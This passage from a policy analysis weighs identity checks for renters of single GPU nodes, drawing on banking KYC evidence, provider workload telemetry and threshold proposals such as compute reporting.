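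The bank figures are a poor guide to checking one person's passport. Nearly all the banks in the survey had 500 to 3,000 KYC employees, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. That is at most eight reviews per employee per month, so the reviews were probably investigations of corporate clients. Latitude.sh already lets customers upload an ID through Stripe, which suggests a small provider can buy the basic check from another company. The $1 million estimate is harder to dismiss, because a full programme also has to cover company owners, secure storage and changes in customers' details.

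Identity checks could also limit researchers' access. ITIF points out that providers would have to examine documents from around the world in many languages. A student with unfamiliar documents could wait days and might lose a scarce node in the meantime. Providers might also have to turn away people they couldn't verify. The team that tested neoclouds' security found that some researchers depend on open models because closed ones refuse their requests.

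Many of the 2024 complaints were about the rule's broad scope. The coalition feared it would cover blogs and private networking services. A rule limited to GPU nodes would avoid those complaints but still raise the problems of stored documents and delay.

### Whether renters would go elsewhere

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, CDT and ITIF all warned that customers might leave American providers. Heim and colleagues also saw this as a risk and considered international agreement essential. The risk is greater for small rentals, because someone who needs eight GPUs can choose among many of the 323 GPU clouds that Nanos and colleagues counted, while few providers can supply tens of thousands of linked GPUs.

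Egan and Heim propose persuading other countries to adopt the same checks, if necessary by threatening to withhold American chips. That might work for large data centres, but would be much harder with a marketplace host who owns one server. A quick check would probably not drive many honest customers abroad, especially if they had to complete it only once. People planning a crime have much more reason to leave, so a purely American rule could miss many of the people it was meant to find, even if most customers stayed.

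Few renters would respond to identity checks by buying hardware, which pays off only with almost constant use. A hosted API is a much easier substitute, and a better one for regulators, because the company running the model can refuse harmful requests. A hospital that rented a node to keep its documents private would lose that privacy by switching to an API.

Tan discusses displacement on a larger scale. Supporters of cloud controls argue that it makes no sense to stop China buying advanced chips while letting it rent them, and that the power to restrict rentals would give Washington leverage. Opponents reply that data centres in Southeast Asia might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the burden of vetting customers, and that Beijing might retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths. American intelligence agencies could also lose information about what Chinese developers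 are doing. These arguments matter for contracts covering thousands of chips, but only the one about the burden of vetting also applies to a single node.

### Deterrence and investigation

The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, reported in 2023 that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse of American infrastructure. Its conclusion appears in many comments on the rule, including those of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which called KYC costly and ineffective. According to ITIF, this is because serious attackers will use stolen identities or other people's accounts. The committee also warned that the market for stolen identities would grow to meet demand.

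This is a good argument about spies and professional criminals, but a weaker one about inexperienced people who are tempted to try something harmful and may think again when asked for a passport. Capable open models make such people more dangerous than they used to be, but neither side has evidence of how many an identity check would deter.

Identity records can also help trace an incident to the people responsible, a use that Heim and colleagues value. If an attack came directly from a rented server, the server's internet address would lead investigators to the provider and then to the account. But if the model only helped someone prepare the attack, investigators might find nothing at the victim's end that points to the server. A card payment already leads to a name at the bank, so a separate identity check adds most when the card was stolen or no bank was involved.

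### Evidence from banking

Banking has the longest record of KYC, and its rules accomplished little without enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, as did customers' attempts to split transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Very large banks can still fail to comply. The Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for systemic KYC failures, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues.

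The costs are easier to measure than the benefits. Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. This share is low, but it doesn't count crimes that people never attempted because they would have had to use their real names. The figures also cover transaction monitoring and reporting, so they can't show what identity checks alone achieved.

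Cloud providers would also have less information than banks for detecting misuse. A bank sees the amount and destination of every payment, as ITIF notes, while a GPU provider generally doesn't see what its customer is doing. Money launderers usually need accounts for repeated transactions, which gives a bank time to notice a pattern, whereas someone renting a node may need it for only one evening. Banks also have a mature system for sharing intelligence between 166 national units, and cloud computing has no equivalent. Experience with banks is therefore better evidence that penalties make companies keep records than that those records would prevent the misuse of AI.

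### What providers can tell without reading customer data

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told Commerce that providers have no way to monitor customers' workloads. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often already collect data on power, network traffic and GPU activity. The two accounts may describe different companies, since the coalition's members are mostly small or medium-sized and many don't specialise in GPUs.

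Such data can reveal a large training run, which keeps thousands of GPUs steadily busy and exchanges little data with the internet. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, but telling training from inference is a different task. Researchers in this field also mostly generated the test workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, so accuracy would probably be lower in a commercial data centre. Even a 5% error rate would mean 500 mistakes in 10,000 rentals, far too many if each led to a report to the government.

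The size of a rental is the provider's clearest clue to how it is being used, but that clue is missing when a customer rents a single node. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers can't currently identify the model without looking at a customer's code or data, and knowing the model wouldn't reveal its purpose. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers watching for unusually heavy inference, such as a long search for software flaws, but says this probably wouldn't stand out. Lambda's test node served 32 requests at once, and a software company running 32 coding agents could look much like an attacker running the same number.

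An identity check triggered by the type of machine would avoid this problem, because the provider always knows which machine it has rented out. But it would apply equally to the software company and the attacker.

### How many people a lower threshold would cover

Egan and Heim's threshold would have covered only a few models in 2023. Commerce expected its much broader rule to affect 100 to 1,000 new accounts per provider. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition considered that estimate far too low if the rule included web hosting.

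Node renters fall somewhere between the two, but providers don't publish how many they have. RunPod's annual revenue of $120 million would pay for about 3,900 month-long rentals of an H200 node, or roughly half a million single evenings. The true numbers must be much lower, because RunPod also rents out many smaller machines and repeat customers would need only one check, but they still depend heavily on whether customers typically rent for an evening or a month.

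The number would also grow as models became more efficient. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already runs on four H200s. A rule meant to cover every machine able to run a frontier-class model would have to include smaller machines as the hardware requirement fell, and each extension would cover more students and hobbyists.

### Options in between

Several proposals would go further than the high-threshold designs without fully verifying every customer. The table shows how they would affect someone who rents one H200 node for four hours.

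| Source | Proposal | Effect on the four-hour renter |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Light checks for all cloud customers, full checks above a frontier threshold | A light check |
| Tan | Strict checks on companies on a US trade blacklist and their affiliates, with audits above a compute threshold | None, unless linked to a blacklisted company |
| *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) | Twice-yearly reports of each customer's total computing | One small entry in a report |
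| *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) | Reports when inference exceeds the computing used to train the model, unless the user is authorised or trusted | None |

The figure in the twice-yearly reports would be each chip's peak speed multiplied by its utilisation, the time in use and the number of chips. At 40% utilisation, the four-hour rental comes to about 5 × 10^19 operations, one two-millionth of Order 14110's training threshold. The proposal to report heavy inference would also leave out nearly all small renters. An H200 node at full speed would need about 13 years to perform as many operations as DeepSeek used to train V3.

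CDT argued that the 2024 proposal's AI training reports, which would name customers, would conflict with the Stored Communications Act. Under that law, the government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain customer records from many cloud providers. CDT did not raise this objection to providers keeping records without reporting them. Microsoft, which had earlier called for KYC in advanced AI, also asked Commerce to collect less information and target it better (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

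None of these proposals sets its trigger at one eight-GPU node. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that customers can avoid a limit on total computing by dividing their work among providers or countries. A one-node trigger would be harder to avoid this way because a very large model needs closely linked GPUs. A spending trigger would be simple for providers that already limit new accounts, but governments would have to keep adjusting it as prices change. RunPod's price for an H200, for example, rose by 15% in one day in October.

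A node-size rule could also require providers to destroy copies of identity documents soon after checking them. CDT requested this for US persons, but it could apply to everyone. Providers would keep a verified name for investigators but no passport scans that could be stolen.
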